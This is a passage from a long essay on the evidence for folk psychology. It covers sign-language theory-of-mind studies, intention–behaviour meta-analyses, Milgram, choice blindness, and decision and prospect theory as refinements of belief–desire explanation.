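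The signers also took a version of the false-belief test, a standard test of whether someone understands that another person can be wrong about the world. As Scientific American describes it, they looked at pictures in which two boys put a toy under a bed. One boy leaves the room, and the other moves the toy. The signers completed the story by choosing between two pictures. To answer correctly, they had to realise that the boy who left would look under the bed, where he still believed the toy was. The test required very little language, so a signer could pass it without knowing a sign for "believe". Most hearing children can solve such problems at about age four.

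The older signers used few signs for mental states and generally failed the test. The people who passed were those who used signs for verbs such as "think" and "know", according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Pyers and Senghas tested the signers again about two years later. By then some of the older ones had begun to use more mental-state signs, and their understanding of false beliefs had improved. The adults had spent more than twenty years living among other people, and the researchers concluded that learning a language contributes something to this understanding that social experience alone does not.

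The improvement over time is the most valuable part of the study. Schooling or age could explain a difference between older and younger signers at a single point in time, but they less easily explain why the same adults did better on the test when their vocabulary improved. However, the groups were small, and nobody assigned the new signs at random. People who were becoming more interested in what others think might have both learned more signs and done better on the test.

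Other studies of deaf people support a link between language and theory of mind. For *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* (2006), Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl tested 22 deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39 and found that those who had access to sign language by the age of ten did better.

The fullest follow-up is Gagne and Coppola's *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017), which compared three groups of Nicaraguan adults. Four were homesigners, deaf people who had never learned a shared language and used gestures they had developed with their hearing families. Six were from the first generation of Nicaraguan signers, and eight were hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

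Gagne and Coppola tried to avoid language almost entirely by letting people experience a false belief. In one task, participants were asked to choose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four cookies. Everyone chose the plate with four, then discovered that those cookies were ceramic. In the other task, participants paired a matchbox with a candle or some cigarettes, then opened the box and found a key. A newcomer then faced the same choices, and participants earned a little money if they correctly predicted what he would do.

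| Group | Passed the cookie task | Passed the matchbox task |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners (4) | 0 | 0 |
| First-generation signers (6) | 3 | 1 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling (8) | 4 | 3 |

People who failed made a consistent error, predicting that the newcomer would choose the plate with two real cookies or match the box with a lock, as if he already knew what they knew. The homesigners could easily say what someone on the other side of a table could see, and they did as well as the other groups at recalling what a photograph showed after the scene had changed. Gagne and Coppola therefore think the homesigners lacked something more specific. Five of the first-generation signers had taken a similar test ten years earlier and had not improved.

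The hearing Spanish speakers had grown up with verbs for thinking and knowing, yet at least half of them failed each task. Either having the words is not enough, or the tasks are a poor measure of what people understand in daily life. It is hard to believe that half the adults in this group, who farmed or ran small family businesses, never realised that a customer could be misinformed. The deaf participants may also have gone wrong because the experimenters were hearing, and deaf people often find that hearing people somehow know things they do not.

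Despite these doubts, the Nicaraguan study is probably the best evidence that folk psychology can make progress. Within about a generation, a community acquired new ways of talking about thoughts, and the people who used them were better at predicting what a mistaken person would do. But the Nicaraguans were catching up with communities that had long had verbs for mental states. Sophocles had plenty of Greek words for thinking, supposing and being deceived, and the plot of *Women of Trachis* depends on a false belief. The study therefore shows that folk psychology can improve, but not that it has improved since the ancient Greeks.

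### Whether mindreading is inherited or taught

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes draws a bolder conclusion from such evidence in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), where she argues that people inherit mindreading through culture and not through their genes. She compares it to reading print, which children learn from people who already can, using general abilities that evolved for other purposes. Parents similarly teach their children about minds, she says, by talking about what people want, think and feel. If Heyes is right, earlier generations could have improved mindreading and later ones could still do so. A community could also lose some of it if adults stopped talking to children about what people think.

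Nativists hold that evolution has given people the core of this ability. Geren, Snedeker and Shafto (2017) cite several studies in which infants and toddlers seem to represent what others have in mind, long before they can pass the standard tests. Sperber points to earlier research by Clark Barrett and others, which found signs of false-belief understanding in young children in several traditional societies. On this view, the Nicaraguan adults may have had the basic ability all along but lacked the practice or the language to use it in a test. However, researchers have since had difficulty repeating several of the infant studies. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* also gives a reason to doubt that the tests are the problem. In deaf children who learned language late, vocabulary and grammar predict success even on tests that use hardly any words,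 which suggests that children need language to develop the reasoning and not only to follow the instructions.

The force of the stagnation charge depends heavily on which view is right. Twenty-five centuries is a short time in human evolution, so a nativist would expect the core of folk psychology to be the same now as it was in Athens. That would be no more a fault than the lack of change in human eyesight, though it would not show that the core is accurate either. If Heyes is right, Churchland's complaint is fairer, because people have been teaching one another to read minds all that time and could have improved the lessons, yet Hyllus's explanation of his mother would still be a good one today.

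## How well beliefs and intentions predict and explain what people do

Defenders of folk psychology think that people correctly explain and predict what others do most of the time. They consider this success the best evidence that beliefs exist.

### From success to truth

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of this argument in *Psychosemantics* (1987). A stranger phones to ask whether Fodor will give a lecture next Tuesday, and Fodor answers that he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. On Tuesday the stranger goes to the airport and finds Fodor there, though nobody could have worked out from physics where he would be that afternoon. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, reports Fodor's view that such predictions succeed so regularly that people hardly notice making them.

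De Brigard (2007), in *What Was I Thinking?*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Folk psychology is a theory.
2. It is a successful theory.
3. If a theory is successful, it is true.
4. So folk psychology is true.

False theories have often predicted well, which counts against step 3. Ptolemy's followers could predict eclipses, although they thought the sun went round the earth. Step 3 appeals to people who think a false theory could keep succeeding only by extraordinary luck, but De Brigard himself rejects it. He adds that Churchland needs the reverse principle, that an unsuccessful theory is false, which is no safer because a true theory might be too hard for anyone to apply.

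Churchland disputes step 2 because he suspects that folk psychology's successes owe more to "selective application and forced interpretation" than to insight. If he is right, people judge folk psychology mostly by easy cases, such as colleagues keeping appointments, and explain surprising behavior by finding a belief or desire that fits it.

De Brigard considers a friend who agrees to meet you at three but forgets and does not come. He thinks it would be an exaggeration to blame the whole of folk psychology for this, especially since folk psychology explains the failure: she would have come if she had remembered. Fodor similarly defended the phrase "all else being equal", which he thought every science above basic physics needs. Geologists, for example, say that a winding river wears away its outer bank, and they do not abandon this claim when a river dries up.

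These replies deal well with a single failed prediction, but they don't establish how often such predictions fail. People also readily explain things by beliefs and desires. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost every viewer attributed propositional attitudes to the shapes. If people can explain a triangle's movements by its desires, they can probably explain most things that way, so the fact that an explanation feels right is weak evidence that it is correct.

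As with the motorist at the red light, everyday predictions may not depend on beliefs at all. Gall finds it odd to suppose that a customer needs a theory to connect her order for coffee with its arrival. Similarly, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues, according to Conscious Entities' *Eliminating common sense* (2015), that a customer can deal with a butcher or a waiter by knowing what butchers and waiters do, without wondering what this particular one believes.

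Fodor's flight is harder to explain in this way. Even if the stranger relies on the rule that people usually do what they say they will do, he has to work out what Fodor was saying he would do, and he may never have heard that exact sentence before. Conscious Entities also cites conversation as something that seems to require attributing beliefs. Folk psychology therefore probably deserves credit for some of its everyday successes. To find out how much, someone has to record what people believe and intend, and then see what they do.

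### Intentions and later behaviour

Social psychologists have done this many times to test the theory of planned behaviour, which Icek Ajzen proposed in 1985. Hochstein used it as an example of how scientists have developed the concept of belief. According to the theory, a person's intention is the immediate cause of what she does. The intention depends on three things, which *The utility of the integrated behavior change model* lists as her attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure she feels, and how easy or difficult she expects the behaviour to be.

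Ajzen derives the attitude from something close to beliefs and desires. Let b be how likely a person thinks an outcome is, and e how good or bad she thinks it would be. Her attitude A is then proportional to the sum of the products over all the outcomes she has in mind:

A ∝ Σ bᵢeᵢ

Suppose a woman is thinking of running three times a week. She rates the likelihood that it will improve her health at 3 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the likelihood that it will hurt her knees at 2. She values better health at +3 and sore knees at −2 on a scale from −3 to +3. Multiplying each likelihood by its value and adding the results gives 9 − 4 = 5, so she is in favour of running.

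In a typical study, people rate these things and say how strongly they intend to act, and the researchers find out some weeks later what they did. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined the results of six meta-analyses. Across 465 studies, the average correlation between intention and later behaviour was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means intentions don't help predict who will do more and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that goes with variation in intention, here about 18 per cent. For food choices, *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* gives a correlation of 0.45, which makes the share about 20 per cent.

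The whole theory does somewhat better. *Linking Perceived Policy Effectiveness and Proenvironmental Behavior* repeats the usual figures of 27 per cent of the variation in behaviour and 39 per cent of the variation in intention, which come from a 2001 meta-analysis by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner. In that meta-analysis, the theory accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in behaviour when people reported their own, but only 21 per cent when someone observed or recorded it, perhaps because people who have announced an intention don't like to admit that they dropped it.

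Intentions sometimes predict very little of what people do at work. *Explaining clinical behaviors using multiple theoretical models* reports that the theory accounted for between 25 and 30 per cent of the variation in what dentists and doctors intended to do. It accounted for less of the variation in what they did: 13 per cent for using dental X-rays, about 3 per cent for treating nose and throat infections, and 0.4 per cent for managing back pain. Clinicians do these things so often that routine may matter more than the intentions they report.

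Intention and behaviour can also correlate because both follow from what a person already does. A woman who ran last month will probably run next month, and will also say she intends to. Conner and Norman therefore looked at 239 studies that took past behaviour into account. The correlation fell to 0.22, so intentions accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation that past behaviour left unexplained.

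This is close to the comparison needed to assess folk psychology, because it shows how much knowing someone's intentions adds to knowing her usual behaviour. It appears to add a little. Conner and Norman suspect that such figures are too low, since researchers usually measure past and later behaviour in the same way, which makes the two look more alike. Past behaviour also results partly from earlier intentions. In one study, intentions helped to predict how people's diets changed over six years, so their small contribution can last.

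The average also does not show that an intention is nearly necessary for this kind of behaviour but far from sufficient. Paschal Sheeran calculated in 2002 that in a typical study 47 per cent of people who intended to do something failed to do it, while only 7 per cent of those who had no such intention did it anyway.

### Changing people's intentions

None of these figures shows that intentions cause behaviour. To show that, researchers have to change some people's intentions and compare their behaviour with that of people whose intentions were left alone. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, found 47 experiments that did this with random assignment. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger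 intention than about 75% of untreated people and did more of the behaviour than about 64% of them.

In 2012 Ryan Rhodes and Lise Dickau found a weaker effect for physical exercise, where a change in intention of 0.45 standard deviations went with a change in behaviour of only 0.15. In *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, Sheeran, Maki and colleagues collected 193 experiments that changed factors thought to influence intentions, such as attitudes and people's confidence that they could carry out a plan. Conner and Norman conclude from such research that a medium-sized change in attitudes or intentions produces a small change in behaviour.

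These experiments are good evidence that something like an intention helps produce behaviour, although a treatment that strengthens an intention may also affect behaviour in other ways. They also show that intentions have less influence than the correlations suggest, as Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*. The gap was already common knowledge, as in the proverb that the road to hell is paved with good intentions. Churchland's law of action allows for it through the clause about conflicting desires, but that clause has to account for nearly half of all cases.

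Psychologists have also found that people can narrow the gap by forming implementation intentions. These are plans that specify when, where and how a person will act, usually in the form "if this happens, I will do that". The woman who wants to run might decide that if it is Tuesday and she has finished work, she will run home. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found that they improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. Anyone can use this technique, and it depends on treating intentions as real states that differ in how specific they are.

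### Beliefs compared with habits and access

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviews meta-analyses of attempts to change what people do, from vaccination to saving energy. It ranks the attempts by what each one aimed to change. It uses "knowledge" for facts that people hold with certainty and "beliefs" for judgements of how probable something is.

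| Effect on behaviour | Aimed at the individual | Aimed at circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Knowledge | Laws and penalties |
| | General skills, such as self-control | Trustworthiness of institutions |
| | General attitudes | What other people approve of |
| | Beliefs | Monitors and reminders |
| | Emotions | What other people do |
| | Skills for the particular behaviour | Material incentives |
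| | Attitudes to the particular behaviour | Social support |
| Strongest | Habits | Access |

The effects at the top of the table are tiny. Teaching people about climate change increased what they did about it by 0.09 standard deviations, so the average person who was taught did more than about 54 of every 100 people who weren't. Giving people information about vaccines multiplied their odds of getting vaccinated by 1.04, and correcting misinformation multiplied them by 0.94. If 50 in 100 people would have been vaccinated anyway, about 51 would be after receiving information and about 48 after a correction. Neuroscience News' *Predicting Human Behavior and How We Can Change It* quotes Dolores Albarracín as saying that attempts to change beliefs also have "negligible effects".

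This may be weaker evidence against a theory that explains actions by beliefs than it looks, because a lesson may not change people's beliefs, or may change only beliefs that do not matter to the decision. Albarracín and colleagues suggest that facts about alcohol might make no difference to people who drink because their friends do. They also did not check whether each intervention changed what it was meant to change.

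Folk psychology would even predict the success of better access. Churchland's law of action applies only to people who are *able* to do what they intend. A woman who wants protection from influenza and believes that a vaccine would provide it will still go without if there is no clinic nearby. She already has the relevant desire and belief, so opening a clinic would let her get vaccinated, while telling her more about vaccines would not.

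Attitudes to the particular behaviour, the nearest thing in the table to desires, also come second among the individual targets. Habits are harder for folk psychology to accommodate. Albarracín and colleagues define them as automatic behaviours that continue even without rewards, so a person may keep doing something that no longer gets her anything she wants. Everyone knows that people have habits, but Churchland's law of action does not account for them.

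### Predicting what other people will do

In these studies, researchers asked people about their intentions. People often have to predict what someone will do without asking, and in the best-known test of this, their predictions were very inaccurate. In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram asked volunteers at Yale to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks went up in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was working for Milgram and received no shocks, but he protested and demanded to stop.

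Milgram described the experiment to 40 psychiatrists and asked them how far people would go. They expected most volunteers to stop by 150 volts, when the man first asked to be let out, and only about one in a thousand to continue to the end. 62 per cent continued to the end. Students predicted that about 1 per cent would do so in an earlier version, but 26 of the 40 volunteers (65 per cent) did.

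Some of the volunteers may not have believed the shocks were real. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues published an analysis that Milgram's assistant had done at the time but Milgram had not published. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. But the psychiatrists' error is too large for such doubts to explain all of it. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, 28 of 40 people were ready to go on, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's version.

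People who know the result can easily explain it by saying that the volunteers trusted the scientist, did not want to make a scene, or thought that he would take responsibility. If everyone had refused, people would have explained that just as easily by sympathy for the victim. This is good evidence for Churchland's suspicion about forced interpretation. But the psychiatrists could have used the same beliefs and desires to predict obedience, and Perry's analysis explains some of the obedience by what the volunteers believed. The psychiatrists seem to have misjudged how much each motive would count.

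Recent trials have tested forecasters on less dramatic behaviour. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tried 54 programmes to encourage exercise on more than 61,000 members of an American gym chain. About 45 per cent of the programmes increased weekly visits, by between 9 and 27 per cent. The best programme offered rewards worth a few extra pence for coming back after a missed workout. Members of the public, professors of behavioural science and practitioners in the field tried to forecast the results, but none of these groups could tell which programmes would work best. In a similar trial in 2022, with nearly 700,000 pharmacy customers, the most effective text message told people that a flu vaccine was waiting for them. Neither experts nor lay people had expected that message to do best.

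Forecasters did much better in a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018). People earned money by pressing two keys in turn as fast as they could, under 15 arrangements of pay and encouragement. The average forecast of 208 academic experts came close to the results. Non-experts made larger errors overall but ranked the arrangements just as well. Most of these arrangements differed in obvious ways, such as how much they paid, whereas many of the gym programmes differed only in detail. People seem able to predict the effect of a large difference in incentives, but not which of several similar messages will work.

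How people make a prediction also matters. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments in which people tried to judge things like whether someone was lying or which activities their spouse would enjoy. Most people expected that imagining the other person's point of view would make them more accurate, but being told to do so didn't help, while talking to the other person did. Fodor's stranger had also asked, which may be why his prediction was so good.

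### Explaining one's own behaviour

Asking works only if people know what they believe and want. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often do not know why they did something. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was best. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, almost everyone said no.

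In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named the first product that came to mind in various categories. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

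Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by inferring a plausible reason for it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking students to judge a job applicant. They varied what the students knew about her, such as whether she was attractive or had spilt coffee. The students' accounts of what had influenced them were mostly wrong, and closely matched the guesses of people who had only heard the experiment described. This supports Churchland's view that people interpret themselves with the same theory they apply to others.

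Critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had set too hard a test. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the researchers could compare versions of an experiment, but each participant saw only one, so no student could observe that other words would have led fewer people to name Tide. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are thinking while they solve a problem, but have to guess when someone later asks why they did something.

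Ben Newell and David Shanks proposed a simpler explanation of the stocking result in 2014. If shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before, they would often choose the last. Position would then have affected the choice only through the order of inspection, and a shopper who said she chose that pair because it seemed best would have been telling the truth. More recent work also suggests that people know more about their ordinary choices than the stocking study implied. Adam Morris and colleagues found that people choosing between options with several features could report quite accurately how much each feature had influenced their choice.

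Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at most 26 per cent of the switches. When they did not notice, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and these were as detailed and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some mentioned a smile or earrings that only the face they had rejected had.

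The same group found this "choice blindness" among 180 shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. In 2012 the group used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to questions about morality. Of 160 people, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed answers, and many defended it.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but before the switch a trained interviewer helped some participants recall in detail how they had made their choice. These participants noticed 80 per cent of the switches, while those without this help again missed most of them. People seem to be able to know more about their choices than they usually bother to find out, and a quick choice between two strangers' faces gives them little reason to try.

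### Chater's claim that people improvise their minds

The psychologist Nick Chater draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Mind is Flat* (2018). He thinks people have no store of hidden beliefs and motives, and that their brains make up an answer on the spot when someone asks why they did something or what they think about a tax. He compares real people to Anna Karenina, because readers can argue about why she threw herself under a train, but there is no fact about her motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks choice blindness shows people inventing their beliefs and motives.

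People are nevertheless fairly consistent, and Chater's explanation is that the brain makes up each new answer by adapting memories of earlier ones. A person's thoughts therefore follow precedents, much as judges' decisions do. This partly explains why a man who supported a party last year supports it now. But if memories of past thoughts reliably lead a person to say and do similar things, they do much of what people expect beliefs to do. Someone who accepts Jackson and Pettit's idea that a belief is whatever plays a certain role could say that Chater has described how the brain stores beliefs.

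Chater's view also fits some mental states better than others. Many people probably have no opinion about a tax until someone asks. But a woman catching an early train bases many separate decisions on when she believes it leaves, such as when to set her alarm, go to bed and order a taxi, without anyone having to ask her. Intentions that predict changes in diet over six years are also hard to explain as made up on the spot. The experiments best support what Chater says about people's explanations of their own behaviour, and only weakly support what he says about the beliefs that guide it.

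### Wrong reasons and wrong categories

Bermúdez thinks eliminativists should rely on experimental findings about what controls behaviour. He wants to abandon folk psychology but finds Churchland's official arguments against it unsatisfactory. In *Arguing For Eliminativism* (2005), he writes that commonsense psychology and scientific psychology give different and often conflicting accounts of the "springs of action". Folk psychology describes people as rational and consistent, with stable characters, and much experimental work casts doubt on this description.

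His argument, in outline, is:

1. Folk psychology says that people act because of beliefs and desires, whose contents they can express in everyday words.
2. Careful experiments show that people often act because of features of a situation that they do not notice or have no words for.
3. So what produces their behaviour is very different from beliefs and desires.

Some of his evidence comes from social psychology, where small changes in a situation affect what people do, and some comes from research on vision. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied D.F., a woman with brain damage from carbon monoxide. She could not say which way a slot was turned, but when they asked her to post a card through it, she turned her hand correctly. They concluded that one system in the brain gives people their conscious view of the world and another guides their movements. *Commonsense psychology, dual visual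 streams, and the individuation of action* (2012) examines arguments that people do not control their actions by intention in the way common sense supposes.

The research on vision shows that beliefs do not guide every detail of a movement. It is less clear that folk psychology ever implied that they did. D.F.'s belief that the researchers wanted her to post the card, along with her desire to help, explains why she posted it. The second visual system explains how she angled her wrist. For Bermúdez's conclusion to follow, unnoticed features would have to explain what people do as well as how they do it, and in far more cases than experimenters have shown.

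The studies by Milgram and by Nisbett and Wilson come closer to the evidence Paul Churchland needs, because people wrongly predicted what Milgram's volunteers would do, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about why they had made their choices. But being wrong about their reasons on some occasions does not show that people never act for reasons. Horgan and Woodward claim only that the principles of folk psychology are by and large correct and that everyday attributions of beliefs and desires are often true. They accept that science could correct or improve folk psychology.

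People can misapply the categories of folk psychology, or the categories themselves can be wrong. A doctor who diagnoses measles in a child with scarlet fever has made the first kind of error, since the correct diagnosis is another disease of the same general sort. A priest who thinks the child has a demon has made the second kind, since no demon caused the illness. We can tell which kind of error an experiment has uncovered by asking whether the correct explanation still refers to beliefs and desires.

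In several of these cases, a belief still explains what people did, even though they were wrong about their reasons. A shopper who says that she chose the best stockings may be right that she thought them best and wrong about what made her think so. People who defend the wrong photograph do so because they falsely believe that they chose it. An insomnia study that Nisbett and Wilson also discussed illustrates this especially clearly. In 1970 Michael Storms and Nisbett gave people with insomnia a dummy pill and told some of them that it would make them feel alert and restless. These people reported falling asleep about 28 per cent sooner than usual. The researchers proposed that they blamed the pill for their restlessness and so worried less about it. The participants rejected this and gave other reasons, such as having finished an exam. If the researchers were right, a belief did help the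 participants fall asleep, but they were wrong about which one. Other researchers later failed to repeat the result, so the study is more useful as an illustration than as evidence for either side.

Other cases fit Bermúdez's view better. Nobody who named Tide did so because of a belief about oceans, and a habit that survives the loss of its reward does not depend on what the person wants. If most behaviour were like this, folk psychology's categories themselves would be mistaken. Conscious Entities suggests that eliminativists need only show that people's circumstances explain everything their beliefs and desires are supposed to explain. That would make folk psychology redundant, even without proof that it is false.

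The experiments on intention count against this. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, so the groups faced much the same circumstances apart from the treatment. Those whose intentions the treatment had strengthened then behaved differently. The difference was modest, smaller than most people would expect of themselves when they make a resolution.

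## Mathematical models built from belief and desire

Intentions affect what people do, but everyday folk psychology is vague about how much. Churchland's law of action, which Horgan and Woodward state in similar terms, allows for conflicting desires but gives no way to tell when they will prevail. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, provides a way. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis described it as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", a passage quoted by Thoma (2021) in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. If he was right, decision theory may be the clearest case of progress in folk psychology since Sophocles.

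### Expected utility

In *Women of Trachis*, Deianeira tells the chorus that she thinks the love charm will work but has never tried it. Sophocles evidently knew that people act on beliefs they are unsure of. Churchland's law of action leaves this out, because it treats a person as either believing something or not.

In decision theory, a belief has a degree between 0 and 1, and each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person wants it. Let pᵢ be how probable she thinks outcome xᵢ is if she does a, and u(xᵢ) the utility of that outcome. The expected utility of doing a is then

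EU(a) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

and the theory is that people choose the act with the highest expected utility. Ajzen's formula for attitudes has the same form.

Suppose Deianeira gives a utility of 10 to winning Heracles back, 0 to no change and −40 to hurting him. She thinks there is a 0.70 chance that the charm will work, a 0.25 chance that it will do nothing and a 0.05 chance that it will hurt him. The expected utility of sending the robe is 7 + 0 − 2 = 5 and that of keeping it is 0, so she sends it. If she had put the chance of success at 0.60 and the chance of harm at 0.20, sending it would have had an expected utility of 6 − 8 = −2, and she would have kept it even though she still thought the charm would probably work.

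Churchland's law covers the second case only through its clause about conflicting desires. The formula specifies when the fear of harm outweighs the hope of success, so it rules out behaviour that the law allows. In Lakatos's terms, this gives the formula more content, but that is an advantage only if someone can find out what the numbers are.

### How Ramsey measured belief and desire

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to do this in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926. He proposed to measure both quantities from a person's preferences among what *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls conditional prospects, such as a weekend in Paris if a coin lands heads and a cinema ticket if it lands tails. The method has three steps:

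1. Find something the person thinks is as likely to be true as false. Suppose a woman prefers the weekend to the cinema ticket, and does not care how the coin lands except for the prizes. Offer her the weekend on heads and the ticket on tails, or the other way round. If she is indifferent, she believes to degree 0.5 that the coin will land heads, by the test that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out.
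2. Use the coin to measure how much she wants other things. Give the weekend a utility of 100 and the cinema ticket 0. If she thinks a restaurant meal is exactly as good as tossing the coin for the weekend or the ticket, the meal has a utility of 50. If she thinks a concert is as good as tossing for the weekend or the meal, the concert has a utility of 75.
3. Use these utilities to measure her other beliefs. Offer her the weekend if tomorrow's early train is on time and the cinema ticket if it is late. If she thinks this is exactly as good as the concert, then 100b + 0(1 − b) = 75, where b is her degree of belief that the train will be on time. So b is 0.75.

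The first step needs a proposition whose truth does not in itself matter to the person. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott objects to this notion and offers a version of Ramsey's method that avoids it.

A more serious difficulty is that the method assumes the woman maximises expected utility. If she dislikes gambling, the numbers will be wrong. Ramsey knew the assumption was risky. He said psychologists had universally discarded the theory that people act entirely on their desires and opinions, but he thought that, like Newtonian mechanics, it was still useful even though it is false.

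The method does make testable claims, however. If the woman's degree of belief about the train is 0.75 when the prizes are a weekend and a cinema ticket, it should also be 0.75 when they are a bicycle and a book. If her choices do not fit together in this way, no beliefs and desires of the kind the theory describes will account for them. This partly answers Churchland's suspicion that users of folk psychology can always find a belief and a desire to fit an action. A man who carries an umbrella may think that rain is likely, or think it unlikely but hate getting wet. Finding a belief and a desire to fit is easy for one action like this, but much harder for a long series of choices.

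Many economists think that a utility only summarises what a person chooses, and that these numbers do not describe mental states. Most philosophers of decision theory consider this a mistake, but Thoma argues that the economists' reading is better even for people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires. If the economists are right, the success of decision theory is little direct evidence that desires exist. But the woman's numbers also predict what she will choose among prizes and bets she has never been offered, which would be surprising if nothing lasting in her corresponded to them.

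Decision theory also raises the problem of credit. The course notes for Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science argue that researchers must take their concepts of belief and desire from decision theory, because neither folk psychology nor philosophy gives them a shared understanding of these concepts. If that is correct, decision theory is an achievement of scientific belief-desire psychology. Ordinary people have adopted a little of it. For instance, they understand a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain and expect one another to act on it. But few multiply probabilities by utilities to work out what a friend will do.

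### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1979 that people regularly violate the expected-utility formula. They gave 95 people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and 80 per cent of them took the certain 3,000. They also offered a choice between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. This time 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000.

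Each of these choices is reasonable on its own, but no utilities can explain both. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies

u(3,000) > 0.80 u(4,000)

and the second implies

0.20 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000)

Dividing both sides of the second inequality by 0.25 gives 0.80 u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first.

Kahneman and Tversky kept the idea of multiplying and adding but changed what goes into the sum. In their prospect theory, the value of a gamble is

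V = Σ π(pᵢ) v(xᵢ)

Here v measures the value of gains and losses relative to the person's current position, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. The function π turns each probability into a decision weight, which is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones short of certainty.

With the typical values that Kahneman and Tversky estimated in 1992, a probability of 0.80 gets a weight of about 0.61, 0.25 gets 0.29 and 0.20 gets 0.26. If we set the value of 3,000 at 1, the value of 4,000 is about 1.29. The 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 0.61 × 1.29, or about 0.79, which is less than the certain 3,000. In the other pair, the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth about 0.34, which is more than the 0.29 for the 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The revised formula therefore yields both popular choices.

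Kahneman and Tversky stressed that decision weights are not degrees of belief. A man who buys a lottery ticket may know exactly how small his chance is and still give it too much weight. So prospect theory implies that two people with the same beliefs and desires can act differently, because they weight the same chances differently. Churchland's law includes nothing like a decision weight.

If prospect theory had only fit choices that researchers already knew about, Lakatos would have called it a patch. Its formula has two adjustable curves, so it can fit more patterns than the old formula and rules out less until someone fixes the shape of the curves. But once Kahneman and Tversky had fixed their shape, the theory had surprising consequences. One is that people will choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains.

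In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman tested whether wording affects people's choices, using a story about a disease that would kill 600 people. In one version, people chose between a health programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose the first. In the other version, the first programme was described as one under which 400 people would die for certain. The outcome was the same, but only 22 per cent chose it. Expected-utility theory implies that the wording should make no difference. By Lakatos's standard this was progress, and it depended on treating what people want as something that affects their choices.

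It is less clear that progress continued. A commentary in *Science*, which the NOMIS Foundation quotes, describes the decades after prospect theory as a time of "theoretical fragmentation, redundancy, and stagnation", in which researchers proposed dozens of competing theories without agreeing on which was best. So Churchland's charge of stagnation against ordinary people also applies to some extent to specialists, who were certainly trying to improve their principles.

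### Inverse planning

Decision theory predicts actions from beliefs and desires. People watching someone usually have to reason in the opposite direction, from what she does to what she thinks and wants. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that observers do this by assuming that other people plan more or less rationally and then working backwards with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

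Write B for a person's beliefs, D for her desires and A for her actions. The rule is

P(B, D | A) ∝ P(A | B, D) × P(B, D)

The probability that she has certain beliefs and desires, given what she did, is proportional to how likely she would be to act that way if she had them, multiplied by how probable they were beforehand.

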